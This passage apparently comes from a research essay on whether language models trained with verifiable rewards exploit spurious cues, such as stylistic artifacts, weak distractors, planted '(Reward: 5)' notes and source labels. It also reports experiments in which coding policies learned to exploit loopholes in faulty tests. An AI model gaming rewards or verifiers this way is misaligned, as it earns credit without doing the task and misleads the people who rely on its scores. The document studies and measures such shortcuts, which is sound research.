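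For wide two-layer networks, Hermann and colleagues derived a condition under which the network relies more on an easily extracted feature than on a more predictive one. Let $a$ be a feature's amplification, which makes it easier to extract, and $\mu$ the distance of each class's mean from zero, in standard deviations. After several approximations, the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product $a\mu$. An intended feature that is right 90% of the time has $\mu \approx 1.28$. The cue in GooseReason-0.7M, with its shift of 0.22 between gold options and distractors, would have $\mu \approx 0.11$, so by this formula it would need about twelve times the amplification of the intended feature to dominate. The estimate is rough because a pretrained language model is very different from a two-layer network.

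Later work has qualified these findings. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that the earlier demonstrations used partly synthetic data because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They define features for networks with a single hidden layer and rigorously establish the bias in those networks. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured a shortcut's availability while varying its correlation with the true label, and found that availability rose with the correlation. A weakly predictive cue may therefore also be less available, which would make a network even less likely to use it. According to the same paper, when several shortcuts affect the label, its availability measure can miss one that the network learns later than the others.

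All of these networks learned from a correct label for every example, and many started from random weights. An RLVR policy instead starts with whatever pretraining has made easy to extract. For a capable model on textbook science, that probably includes plenty of chemistry, which is much more useful than a faint stylistic cue. On olympiad proofs far beyond a small model's ability, the content scores may be close to useless. If so, the policy has no stronger signal than the cue, and the cue's gradient is the one in the first row of the table. Exploitation is therefore most plausible on items the policy can't otherwise solve.

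Whether a policy exploits a signal also depends on the signal's strength. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), a reinforcement learning experiment, a cue produced a clear shortcut when at least 80% of the training examples containing it fitted the pattern, but mostly did not at 70% or below.

### Eliminating weak distractors

In multiple-choice RLVR, the strongest rival explanation to a stylistic cue may be another shortcut. In the item about ammonia and copper sulphate, counting hydrogen atoms is enough to rule out two distractors: the one in which ammonia becomes ammonium and a free electron, where three hydrogens turn into four, and the one with the wrong ion as a product, where five turn into four. A policy that does this uses some chemistry, but not the fact that ammonia acts as a weak base, which the item was meant to test.

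Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, studied how the quality of distractors (wrong options) affects training. They took ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, and cut each down to the correct answer and one distractor. To rank the distractors, they had a model answer each question eight times and counted how often it chose each one. One set of training runs kept the distractor chosen least often, another kept the one chosen most often, and a third kept one at random. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B on each version, then gave them the same ten-option test. The table shows the models' accuracy in per cent when each model's own answers were used to rank the distractors.

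| Distractors kept in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The weakest | 49.36 | 39.87 |
| One at random | 52.44 | 46.66 |
| The strongest | 53.22 | 46.98 |
| All nine | 58.61 | 50.07 |

Qwen scored seven points lower when trained with the weakest distractor than with the strongest. Both versions of the training data had the same questions with two options each, so neither the number of options nor the subject matter explains the gap. During training on weak distractors, the share of questions the model got right on every attempt rose quickly, and its answers grew shorter. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that it was skipping detailed reasoning.

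The accuracies alone don't establish that interpretation, though it is plausible. GRPO makes no update on a question that the model always gets right, so the runs with weak distractors may have done worse mostly because they ran out of useful questions, without the model learning any bad habit. The shorter answers are slight evidence for elimination, but a model also needs fewer words to answer an easy question honestly.

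Guo and colleagues provide more useful evidence because they directly measured how often sampled answers were right for the wrong reasons. DeepSeek-V3.1 judged the answers, and people checked its judgements. Going from two options to ten cut the share of such answers from 24.1% to 9.5%. On a set of medical questions, replacing weak distractors with stronger ones cut it from 26.0% to 11.0%. Policies collect a good deal of reward without sound reasoning, and better distractors reduce the amount.

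They model the chance that flawed reasoning still lands on the correct answer as

$$(1 - \lambda)\,s + \frac{\lambda}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of options, $\lambda$ is the weight of pure guessing, and $s$ is the policy's systematic preference for the correct option despite the flaw. A weak distractor raises $s$, and so would a stylistic cue to provenance. Both shortcuts draw on the same pool of items, those that the policy can't solve properly. If elimination already settles most of them, a faint difference in rare words has few left to settle. The nine-option format that Lu and colleagues chose to discourage elimination may therefore leave more room for provenance.

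### The case for removing the cue anyway

None of these doubts shows that a detectable cue is safe, and there is a good argument for removing one as soon as it is detected. In the toy model, the gradient towards a useful cue is positive however weak the cue is. An experiment that finds no exploitation covers only one model and one training budget, but GooseReason-0.7M is public, and other people can train larger models on it for far longer. Xin acknowledges that 60 steps is well below production scale, and that the result is evidence against a readily learned shortcut but doesn't rule out one appearing in a much longer run. Correcting the corpus would protect every later run, each of which would otherwise need its own experiment. The policies might also find stronger cues than a classifier limited to five surface features could.

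Removing the signal may also take little time. Guo and colleagues repaired the distractors for about 10,000 medical questions by repeatedly generating new candidates and keeping those that fooled the model more often. Seven rounds took about an hour and a half on eight GPUs, against 18 to 20 hours for the training itself, so the repair used under 10% of the total time. It also raised average accuracy on five medical benchmarks, from 40.89% to 42.62% for Qwen and from 49.45% to 51.90% for Llama. If a repair is this quick and also raises accuracy, it seems better to make it than to wait for proof that the policy exploits the signal.

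That comparison is favourable because the dataset was small and the training used a lot of compute. At the same rate per item, seven rounds on the 673,125 items of GooseReason-0.7M would take about 800 GPU-hours, while Lu and colleagues used 1,100 for the additional training of their 1.5-billion-parameter model. A single round of rewriting would take perhaps 130 to 180 GPU-hours, which a large laboratory could afford but which is not negligible. The gains also came from making distractors more tempting, so there is no obvious reason to expect them from a repair that only evened out the distractors' style.

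### False alarms and damaged items

Someone trying to remove every detectable cue would never finish. Geirhos and colleagues observe that even large real-world datasets usually contain many opportunities for shortcuts, and that making a dataset bigger doesn't remove them. A larger dataset does make them easier to detect. With as many options as Xin had, an AUROC of 0.51 would be more than three standard errors above chance. A policy that relied only on such a cue would get about 26% of four-option items right, compared with 25% by chance. An auditor who treated every statistically significant result as a defect would find fault with nearly any corpus of this size, including those whose cues no policy would ever exploit.

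Discarding the flagged items also risks losing useful training data. The science items in GooseReason-0.7M have about as much surface signal as the mathematics items, and Lu and colleagues' smaller model improved most in science when they added the corpus.

Rewriting items instead of discarding them can introduce errors. When Guo and colleagues generated new distractors for 5,000 medical questions, 652 candidates across 222 questions (4.44%) meant the same as the correct answer. For example, one candidate was "thiamine" where the answer was vitamin B1. An automatic check for equivalent meaning caught these, so the count excludes any it missed.

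A careless repair can produce an item with two correct options, only one of which earns the reward. If the options include both thiamine and vitamin B1, for example, a policy that knows they are the same vitamin will be marked wrong about half the time. Such an item is worse than a waste of training time, because medical knowledge can't separate the two options and the policy can improve only by learning some other difference between them, such as style.

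Code is even easier to damage by paraphrasing, because a language model asked to paraphrase a distractor with a one-token fault may silently correct it. Xin anticipated this when building a paraphrased version of the corpus, and instructed the model to change only variable names, formatting and comments in code, leaving operators and control flow alone. The model paraphrased mathematics and science in full.

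Accuracy still fell on the paraphrased test items as a whole, from 28.3% to 21.2% for the policy trained on the original data and from 29.9% to 23.3% for the one trained on paraphrased data. The first policy may have lost a cue it relied on, but it is at least as likely that paraphrasing damaged the items, since the second policy had trained on paraphrased items and lost almost as much accuracy. The paraphrasing model had only 3 billion parameters, and a stronger one might do better.

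A repair is easiest to justify when a program can confirm that the answer key still holds. This is trivial to check after shuffling the options, and often possible after renaming the variables in a piece of code, by running both versions and comparing the results. A program can't check a reworded step in an olympiad proof, so someone would have to read the items. Rewriting hundreds of thousands of proofs and textbook answers without that check would probably do more harm than a cue that adds six points to a guessing policy's score and under one point to a competent policy's. The case for repairing the data as a precaution is much stronger for a long training run on items the model can't yet solve, because training has the most time to reinforce the cue and the model is least likely to earn reward by solving the items instead.

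## Exploitation: a definition by intervention

Accuracy on ordinary test items can't show whether a policy uses a cue, because on those items the cue and the task usually lead to the same answer. In the example from Geirhos and colleagues, a network could tell stars from moons by shape, by position or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and do equally well on new pictures of the same kind. To find out which rule a network follows, an experimenter has to change one feature and keep the others fixed.

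### Cue sensitivity

The same idea gives a definition for multiple-choice items. Let $x$ be the content of an item (the question and what its options mean), and let $a$ be one of the options. Set $z = 1$ if the cue marks option $a$ and $z = 0$ if the cue is neutral. The cue sensitivity of a policy $\pi$ is

$$S(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\pi(a \mid x, z=1) - \pi(a \mid x, z=0)\big],$$

the average change in the probability of choosing an option when the cue starts to favour it and nothing else changes. If a policy picks option B 20% of the time without the cue and 32% of the time with it, that item contributes 0.12. The reinforcement learning experiment in *Spurious Tool Use* measured the same kind of difference in how often a policy called a tool.

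The subtraction is essential because a model can favor the marked option for reasons unrelated to the mark. Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, fine-tuned language models on questions in which the note "(Reward: 5)" always appeared beside the correct option, then moved the note to a wrong one. One model, trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, gave the marked wrong option the highest score on 17.3% of items. But it gave option A the highest score on every item, with or without the note, so 17.3% was just the share of items whose marked option was A, and the model's measured sensitivity was zero. In a related model that training had moved further from its starting point, the wrong option scored highest on about 62% of items with the note beside it and 14% without the note.

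Probabilities are also more informative than counts of changed answers. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fall from 0.95 to 0.85 is a real change in a model's output but leaves its top answer the same. An RLVR policy is rewarded on sampled answers, so a shift of that size affects its average reward. An experimenter who can't read the probabilities directly can estimate them by repeated sampling. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) samples a model ten times with a cue in the prompt and ten times without it. In half of its test cases, the model's answer agrees with the cue but would have been the same without it, so agreement alone is poor evidence that the model relies on the cue.

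An easier check uses existing examples without editing them. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, takes the training examples that contain a cue but have a label that contradicts it. If the classifier predicts the cue's usual label more often on these examples than on examples without the cue, the cue passes the check. But the two groups can also differ in topic, length or difficulty, so *UNMASK* uses this check only to decide which cues to test with edited inputs.

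### Four claims and their comparisons

A positive cue sensitivity shows that a policy relies on the cue. This reliance is exploitation only if the policy acquired it in training. Someone deciding whether to repair a corpus also needs to know whether the artifact in the data caused the reliance and whether the reliance increases reward. Each of these four claims needs a separate comparison.

| Claim | Comparison |
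|---|---|
| The policy is sensitive to the cue | The same items with the cue set to one value or the other |
| Training increased the sensitivity | The policy before and after training |
| The artifact caused the increase | A policy trained on data with the artifact and one trained on data without it |
| The sensitivity earns reward | Reward on items like the training data, with the cue in place and with it neutralized |

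An example with invented numbers shows how a policy can be sensitive to a cue even when the artifact did not cause that sensitivity. Two copies of a model are trained for the same number of steps, one on the original corpus (the artifact arm) and the other on a version in which the cue no longer predicts the answer (the control arm). Both then answer the same test items twice, once with the cue neutral and once with the cue on a particular wrong option. The table gives the probability of choosing that wrong option for each arm and cue setting.

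| | Cue neutral | Cue on the wrong option | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Artifact arm** | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| **Control arm** | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.12 |

The artifact arm is clearly sensitive, at 0.12. Suppose the untrained model had a sensitivity of 0.07, so that training increased it. The control arm also rose from 0.07 to 0.12, so the artifact's effect is 0.12 − 0.12 = 0, and repairing the corpus would not reduce the sensitivity. An engineer who ran only the artifact arm would see the increase and wrongly blame the corpus. Perhaps practice on any multiple-choice data makes this model more sensitive to the wording of the options. If the control arm had stayed at 0.07, the artifact would have accounted for the whole increase of 0.05.

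(Real arms also differ by chance. Two runs on identical data can end up with different sensitivities, so a small difference between arms means little without several runs of each.)

Jia and Wu compared training arms and found exploitation. They trained models on science questions and varied how often the reward note appeared beside the correct option, while keeping every training label correct. Models trained with the note beside the correct option half the time followed it to a wrong option on 5.3% of test items, compared with 94.6% for models trained with it always beside the correct option (averages over three runs). The models learned by imitating the correct letter, not by reinforcement, so the result illustrates the method but doesn't predict what RLVR would do.

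A policy can also be quite sensitive to a cue that earns it very little. Suppose each item has four options and the cue marks one of them. Marking an option raises its probability by 0.12, taken evenly from the other three. If the cue marks the gold option in a share $q$ of the items, the policy gains 0.12 on those and loses 0.04 on the rest, so the average change in reward is

$$0.12\,q - 0.04\,(1 - q).$$

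With $q = 0.25$, the cue is useless and the gain is zero. A policy that followed only a cue as weak as the one in GooseReason-0.7M would be right 31% of the time. With $q = 0.31$, the gain is just under 0.01, so a sensitivity of 12 percentage points raises accuracy by about one point.

### Cue-conflict items

In a cue-conflict item, the task and the cue point to different answers. If the gold option is C, for example, the experimenter attaches the cue to B. A policy that solves the task picks C, and one that follows the cue picks B.

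*When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata et al., 2026) builds such conflicts for robot policies that receive camera images and a written instruction. The training demonstrations pair task $T_A$ only with an irrelevant visual cue $Z_A$, and task $T_B$ only with another irrelevant cue $Z_B$, so a policy could infer the task from the cue and ignore the instruction. The test swaps the cues, pairing $T_A$ with $Z_B$ and $T_B$ with $Z_A$, so a policy that follows the instruction behaves differently from one that follows the cue.

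In one simulated version, a robot has to put a cube on a blue mat to its left or a red mat to its right. In training, the background is always brown for the left-hand task and white for the right-hand one. Gerigk and colleagues counted how often each policy succeeded and, separately, how often it attempted the task that went with the background. Here are the results for two of the policies, in per cent:

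| Policy | Success, training pairs | Success, crossed pairs | Attempted the cued task, crossed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 98 | 5 | 0 |
| π0 | 94 | 0 | 100 |

The two policies perform similarly on the training pairs, and both almost always fail on the crossed pairs, but only π0 had learned the shortcut. SmolVLA never attempted the wrong task, so the unfamiliar combination must have disrupted it in some other way. Counting failures would not reveal this difference, so an experimenter has to record which wrong answer a policy gives. Measures based only on accuracy can miss this difference, including the exploitation gap that Xin uses (accuracy on neutralized items minus accuracy on items where the cue is meant to favour a wrong option).

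The experiment also bears on whether a dataset determines what a policy exploits. SmolVLA was pretrained on other robot data. A copy whose action-producing part started from random weights was trained on the same demonstrations and attempted the cued task on every crossed trial. These policies were trained by imitation, but there is no obvious reason for starting weights to matter less in RLVR.

Conflict items can miss a cue's effect because they test it against everything else the policy has learned. A policy that assigns C a high probability based on the chemistry will pick C even if the cue makes B somewhat more probable. The share of items on which the policy picks the cued answer can therefore be zero while cue sensitivity, measured in probabilities, is positive.

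### Hard cases for the definition

**Redundant cues.** Suppose gold options tend to have both numbered steps and a certain stock phrase, and a policy picks an option with probability 0.70 if it has at least one of these cues and 0.25 if it has neither. If an option has both, deleting either one leaves the probability at 0.70 because the other remains. An experiment that deletes only one cue from such options would therefore measure zero sensitivity, even though the policy relies heavily on style.

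Deleting both cues reveals the difference of 0.45, and so does adding either one to a plain option. But if the policy responded only to both cues together, adding one to a plain option would have no effect, while deleting one from an option with both would remove the whole effect. Testing all four combinations covers both cases. Ten suspected cues would require 1,024 combinations, so in practice someone has to guess which cues might substitute for each other.

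When the signal is deleted, a model may still do well by solving the task. Jia and Wu's models answered 72–78% of commonsense questions correctly on average without the reward note, so a test that only deleted the note would have suggested they didn't depend on it. But when the note stood beside a wrong option, they chose that option on 97–100% of the items. On mathematics problems, deletion exposed the dependence. Accuracy without the note was 32–41%, compared with 81–87% for models trained with a note that was right only half the time. Jia and Wu don't claim to know why the two tasks differed, since the training recipes differed too.

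Averaging can hide a policy's reliance on a cue that matters only when the policy is unsure. If the cue adds 0.30 to an option's probability on the tenth of items that are hard for the policy, and has no effect on the rest, the average sensitivity is only 0.03. Yet a shortcut would help the policy most on those hard items.

Some of this happens even when the weight on the cue is the same for every item. In the toy model from the previous section, raising an option's cue value by one unit multiplies its odds by $e^{\theta}$. With $\theta = 0.5$, an option at 25% rises to about 35%, while an option at 2% rises only to about 3.3%. In percentage points, the first increase is about eight times the second, although $\theta$ is the same for both.

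Comparing cue sensitivity before and after training can therefore be misleading. A policy that gets better at chemistry becomes more confident in its answers, so its cue sensitivity falls even if $\theta$ hasn't changed. The change in log-odds avoids this problem because it equals $\theta$ at any starting probability, but it overweights shifts between tiny probabilities that rarely affect an answer. It is best to report both measures and to group the items by the policy's confidence without the cue.

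The definition requires an edit to leave the content unchanged, which is hard to achieve by rewriting text. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence and kept the gender the same, it changed its answer on 14.1%. Rewording alone could therefore account for most of the apparent effect of gender.

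Their remedy is to compare each targeted edit with a harmless one that changes about as many tokens. When they applied this control to an earlier finding that models giving medical advice respond to a patient's gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 tests were statistically significant. With the same control, a gender bias remained clearly visible in a task where models guess people's occupations from short biographies.

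A paraphrase is a poor choice of harmless edit when the cue is to a text's provenance. If the cue is GPT-5's style, paraphrasing may remove it, when the control edit is supposed to leave it intact. A better control would change the text but keep its style, for instance by replacing names or quantities consistently throughout an item. Even a targeted rewrite by a language model can have side effects. *RATE* (2024) used rewrites to measure what reward models respond to, and found that they sometimes altered grammar or tone as well as the attribute under study, which affected the measured reward.

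The pattern of errors can help distinguish a policy that follows the cue from one confused by the edit. Suppose accuracy on four-option items falls by 12 points when the cue moves to a wrong option. If the edit merely made the items confusing, the lost answers should spread over the three wrong options, roughly 4 points each. If the policy followed the cue, most of them should go to the marked option. But an edit can also damage an item in a way that favors one wrong option. For example, if a rewrite accidentally corrects the mistake in a distractor, a policy that answers by solving the problem will tend to choose it. A control arm is a better safeguard because its policy is tested on the same damaged items. Subtracting its response removes the effect of the damage, as long as both policies react to the damage equally.

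A model may favour an option with the note "(Reward: 5)" without any fine-tuning on such notes, because ordinary text associates high numbers with good things. Jia and Wu found signs of this. A Qwen3 model fine-tuned only on general instructions, with no such notes, followed the misplaced note on 59.7% of items. The rate was 16.4% for a copy fine-tuned on commonsense questions without notes, and 97.0% for one fine-tuned on the same questions with notes.

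The last two figures differ by about 81 points, but training on the notes may have raised the model's rate of following them by less than that. Jia and Wu didn't report how often the original model followed the note. If it started near 60%, training with notes added only about 37 points, and training without them removed more than 40. Jia and Wu raise this possibility and suggest that the notes may partly have prevented ordinary training from suppressing an existing habit.

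The gap between arms would still be real, and removing the notes from the data would still be worthwhile. But the explanation of how the habit arose would change, and an experimenter can only settle that by testing the model before training. The untrained model is also a useful control for faulty verifiers. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a round of sampling from it predicted fairly well where wrongly rewarded answers would later appear.

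### Models that can ignore the context

Before RLVR existed, researchers in natural language processing had already faced the difference between a shortcut being available in a dataset and a model using it. After hypothesis-only baselines did well on datasets such as SNLI, many concluded that models trained on the full examples must be ignoring the premise. Feng and colleagues had warned against trusting a dataset just because such a baseline fails on it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, questioned whether a successful baseline shows that full-input models ignore the premise.

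They trained the language model RoBERTa on SNLI twice, once with only the hypothesis and once with the premise as well. The first model labelled 70% of the test examples correctly, and the second 91%. They then picked examples that the hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had got right, where an artifact was most likely to be present. For each one, they rewrote the premise by hand so that the correct label changed, without altering the hypothesis.

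In one example, the premise is that a little girl is walking an ox in a lush green field, and the hypothesis is that she is riding her ox in a desert, so the label is contradiction. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the middle of the Sahara, so the label becomes entailment. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would give the same answer both times.

Srikanth and Rudinger edited 300 SNLI examples, 50 for each of the six possible changes of label. RoBERTa averaged about 73% on them, but its accuracy varied by type of edit. It got 90% of the changes from contradiction to entailment right and only 42% of those from neutral to entailment, so their description of its accuracy as consistently above 70% isn't true of every type. The word-counting model, given the full edited examples, scored 16%, so individual words in the new premises did not reveal the correct labels.

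Another 300 examples came from a related task, in which a model decides whether a new piece of information makes a hypothesis more or less likely. After the edits, RoBERTa answered about 75% of those correctly.

These are cue-conflict items made in the opposite way from Jia and Wu's, by keeping the cue and changing the content until the two disagree. The results show that RoBERTa used the premise, as the title claims, but not that it ignored the artifact. The related task has only two labels, so every error on an edited example gave the old label. The error rate was about 25%, up from 18% on the ordinary test set. Part of that rise may come from the artifact and part from oddly worded edits. The artifact's effect could also be larger than the rise suggests, because the selected examples were probably easier than average before editing. A model can use the content and the cue together, so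 measuring the cue's contribution requires an experiment that changes the cue.

### Information that a model encodes but doesn't use

Looking inside a model does not by itself show which signals it uses. In probing, a researcher trains a small classifier to predict some property of the input from the model's internal activations. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain information about that property, but the model may not use it.

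Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested that step with models they trained to judge relations between sentences. Every main verb in the training examples was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then trained probes to tell past from present tense using each model's representation of a sentence. For one typical model, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 82.9% when the model had instead trained on an equally large sample of mixed tenses.

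Much of the information had come from the word representations that the models started with. When Ravichander and colleagues replaced these with random ones in the same type of model and trained on the full dataset, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. An RLVR policy starts with far more pretrained knowledge than these models did, so it would be unsurprising if a probe detected GPT-5's style in the policy's activations. That result would support the premise that the policy can represent the cue, but would give no evidence that the policy acts on it.

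In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) went further by removing the information and checking whether behaviour changed. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the direction it relied on from the activations, and repeated this until no new linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common value. They then passed the altered activations to the part of the language model BERT that predicts words.

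| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction before | After removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (detailed) | 89.5 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

The probe could find the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always giving the more common answer, yet BERT predicted words just as well without that information. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use it in earlier layers, so the finding applies only to the stage at which they removed it.

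The last column shows why such experiments need controls. Removing grammatical relations did a lot of damage, but it took deleting 738 directions, and deleting 738 random directions did almost as much, so most of the damage came from the size of the deletion. For part of speech, the gap between 12.3% and 56.5% is much better evidence that BERT was using the property.

Gerigk and colleagues also found that a cue can remain fully detectable in a robot policy that has stopped following it. They devised a training method that discourages reliance on visual cues, and in one simulated setting it cut π0's rate of attempting the cued task from 99% to 0%. Linear probes could still identify the task from the visual features afterwards.

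### Adding and removing internal directions

Researchers can apply the same kind of intervention to policies trained by reinforcement learning. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained coding models with GRPO on programming tests that had known loopholes, so the shortcut was a faulty verifier rather than an artifact in the data. They looked for directions in the activations that corresponded to three kinds of reasoning: judging whether a program is correct, predicting whether the tests will accept it, and spotting a way to exploit the difference. To find each direction, they averaged the activations on examples where the model showed a lot of that reasoning and subtracted the average on examples where it showed little.

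Ablating a direction means removing its component from the activations while the model runs, and injecting it means adding more of it. Ablating all three directions together lowered the rate of exploiting the tests by 26 percentage points, and injecting them raised it. Random directions had less effect. Ablating the three directions lowered accuracy on coding problems without the faulty tests only from 61% to 59%, whereas ablating a direction associated with coding success lowered it to 44%.

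This kind of intervention leaves the prompt unchanged, so it can't accidentally alter the prompt's grammar or meaning. It also shows that something along those directions affects what the policy does, which probing does not show.

It is less clear what that something is. In the same experiment, ablation reduced the number of partly correct programs that passed the faulty tests without cheating, and increased ordinary failures. The directions evidently carried more than an inclination to cheat, and Beigi and colleagues don't present the ablation as a clean remedy. A failed ablation would also be hard to interpret, because the policy might represent the cue along other directions or in other layers.

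Ablating a direction in a trained policy also doesn't show which training data produced it. The direction could come from pretraining or from reinforcement learning on any data, and telling these apart still requires an untrained model and a control arm. Ablation is more useful with paired inputs. If a policy's cue sensitivity is 0.12, and ablating a direction lowers it to 0.02 on the same items while ablating random directions leaves it at 0.12, most of the cue's influence depends on that direction.

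## Experiments that found exploitation

*Spurious Tool Use* describes an experiment in which reinforcement learning taught a policy to follow an artifact in its training data. The experimenters planted the artifact, so they knew what to test for. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, to answer questions using web search and a Python interpreter. The model calls a tool by writing a query or code between tags, and receives the result as text before it continues.

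Half of the 1,000 training questions were factual questions from Natural Questions, where a search often helps, and half were mathematics problems from DeepMath, where running code can help. The experimenters added a cue to every factual question and to none of the mathematics problems. They tried three cues in separate runs: a made-up source label in the style of a web index, a tag containing the word "REFERENCE", and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. None of these cues affects whether a question needs a search.

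Training lasted 30 GRPO steps. Each step used 64 questions with eight sampled answers each, so the policy produced about 15,000 answers and trained on each question roughly twice. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, regardless of how many searches the policy made.

### The same problems with and without the cue

The experimenters gave each policy mathematics problems twice, once with the cue and once without. The problems came from DeepMath and from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems that the policy had not trained on. Web search helps little with either set, so any rise in searches when the cue appears directly measures cue sensitivity. The table gives that rise in percentage points. The control arm trained on the same questions without any cue.

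| Cue | DeepMath, control arm | DeepMath, cue arm | GSM8K, control arm | GSM8K, cue arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer tags | 1.5 | 21.7 | 1.8 | 9.5 |
| Web-index label | −0.3 | 19.9 | 1.4 | 39.2 |
| Reference tag | 1.0 | 7.7 | 1.4 | 20.1 |

In the strongest conditions, the cue raised searches by 21.7 points on DeepMath and 39.2 on GSM8K, compared with 1.5 and 1.4 in the matching control arms. The cue changed the untrained model's searches by at most 0.4 points. These comparisons support three of the four claims from the previous section: the policy is sensitive to the cue, training increased that sensitivity, and the artifact caused the increase.

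The control arm also learned to search on factual questions, but the labels barely affected it. This is evidence against the possibility that the untrained model already tended to search after such a label, but too weakly to notice until training made searching common. Testing the untrained model alone could not rule this out, because it almost never searched on mathematics problems.

The fourth claim, that the sensitivity increases reward, remains open. Nobody reported how the trained policies did on factual questions without the cue. A policy can presumably recognize a factual question by reading it, in which case the cue adds little. It may still have learned to respond to the cue, because GRPO makes successful answers more probable given everything in the prompt, and every successful search on a factual question came after the cue. The cue never appeared on a mathematics problem, so no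 update trained the policy to ignore it there.

Accuracy alone would have been a poor measure of whether a policy had learned the shortcut. On GSM8K, the web-index label raised the search rate from 0.9% to 40.1%, but accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 83.0%, because the policy could ignore what it found and solve the problem itself. The control arm lost 2.4 points when the same label appeared, so by the exploitation gap, the arm that had learned the shortcut would look slightly better than the control arm. The shortcut reduced accuracy more with the answer tags, where the cue arm fell from 93.4% to 81.6% while the control arm stayed at 89.2%.

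### Cues that failed

The experimenters also tried the reverse, adding cues that suggest programming to the mathematics problems and testing for needless Python calls on factual questions. The cues were a header from a Jupyter notebook (a common environment for running Python), the line that opens many Python scripts, and a tag containing the word "CODE". Like the search cues, they predicted the type of question perfectly, but no shortcut appeared. The largest rise in needless Python calls was 5.2 points, for the script line, compared with 4.1 points for the control arm on the same test.

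*Spurious Tool Use* attributes the difference to how well the policy learned to use each tool. During training, accuracy on held-out factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on DeepMath stayed between 45% and 50%. The policy had learned to use search well but had made no progress with Python, so it had no newly successful use of Python to associate with the cue.

The code cues might also have failed because they were bad cues. To separate the two explanations, the experimenters swapped the cues, putting the code cues on factual questions and the search cues on mathematics problems. The table below shows the largest effect in each combination after subtracting the matching control arm. The effect is measured as extra searches on mathematics problems when the cues were on factual questions, and as extra Python calls on factual questions when the cues were on mathematics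 problems.

| Questions that carried the cue in training | Cues that suggest search | Cues that suggest code |
|---|---|---|
| Factual (accuracy rose) | 37.8 | 5.7 |
| Mathematics (accuracy flat) | 2.7 | 1.4 |

Only a search cue on factual questions had a large effect. A cue therefore seems to have a large effect only when training is making a behaviour more successful and the model already associates the cue with that behaviour. The second condition fits the earlier finding that networks rely more on features that are easy to extract, since a pretrained model already connects source labels with looking things up.

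Each condition had one training run with one random seed, so we can't directly measure how much two identical runs would differ. But in the three combinations without a clear shortcut, the 18 differences between a cue arm and its control range from −5.6 to +5.7 points. If these reflect only chance, differences of up to about six points mean little. The strongest results are far outside that range, while the reference tag's 6.7 on DeepMath is barely outside it. The 5.7 comes from the notebook header, which raised searches by 3.5 points in the cue arm and lowered them by 2.2 in the control arm. *Spurious Tool Use* treats the 3.5 as ordinary variation, which is probably right.

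The evidence for competence is weaker than it would seem from the number of runs, because they covered only two training tasks. The policy learned one and not the other, but the tasks also differed in subject, tool and starting accuracy. A better test would train the policy on easier mathematics problems where Python clearly helps, until it uses Python well, and then check whether the code cues begin to work.

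### How reliable the cue has to be

In the main experiment, every question with the cue was factual. The experimenters then weakened the answer-tag cue by also putting it on some mathematics problems. At 80% correlation, for example, four out of five questions with the cue were factual. The table gives the rise in searches caused by the cue, in percentage points.

| Share of cued questions that were factual | DeepMath | GSM8K |
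|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The drop from 11.7 points to zero between 80% and 70% looks like a threshold, possibly because the added mathematics problems supplied the missing examples in which the cue appears but searching doesn't help. But each row is a single run, and repeated runs might show a gradual decline or a drop somewhere else. *Spurious Tool Use* does not establish whether the threshold holds for other cues or longer training.

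The cue in GooseReason-0.7M, which has an AUROC of 0.562, is much weaker than any cue that worked in these experiments. AUROC and the first column of the table measure slightly different things, but a useless cue would score 50% on both.

### Penalizing the unnecessary step

The shortcut survived training because the reward did not penalize unnecessary searches. In further runs, GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, judged whether each tool call was necessary to answer the question, and each unnecessary call reduced the reward by 0.5. A correct answer with one unnecessary search then earned 0.5 instead of 1.

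The penalty means GRPO can learn from a problem even when every answer is correct. Suppose all eight answers to a problem are correct, but two include a needless search. Under the original reward, all eight score 1 and every advantage is zero. With the penalty, the two answers with searches score 0.5, so they get negative advantages and become less probable.

The penalty reduced the effect of all three cues to 0.3 points or less without lowering accuracy. On GSM8K problems with the web-index label, accuracy was 92.8%, compared with 83.0% for the policy trained without the penalty. The penalized policies hardly ever searched on mathematics problems, so they could still have some tendency to respond to the cue without it noticeably affecting the number of searches.

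An engineer can use this method without knowing what the cue is, but must know which behaviour is unwanted. The judge must also be able to see that behaviour, such as a tool call, so the method doesn't work on multiple-choice items when the judge sees only the chosen letter.

### Answers that list cases instead of stating a rule

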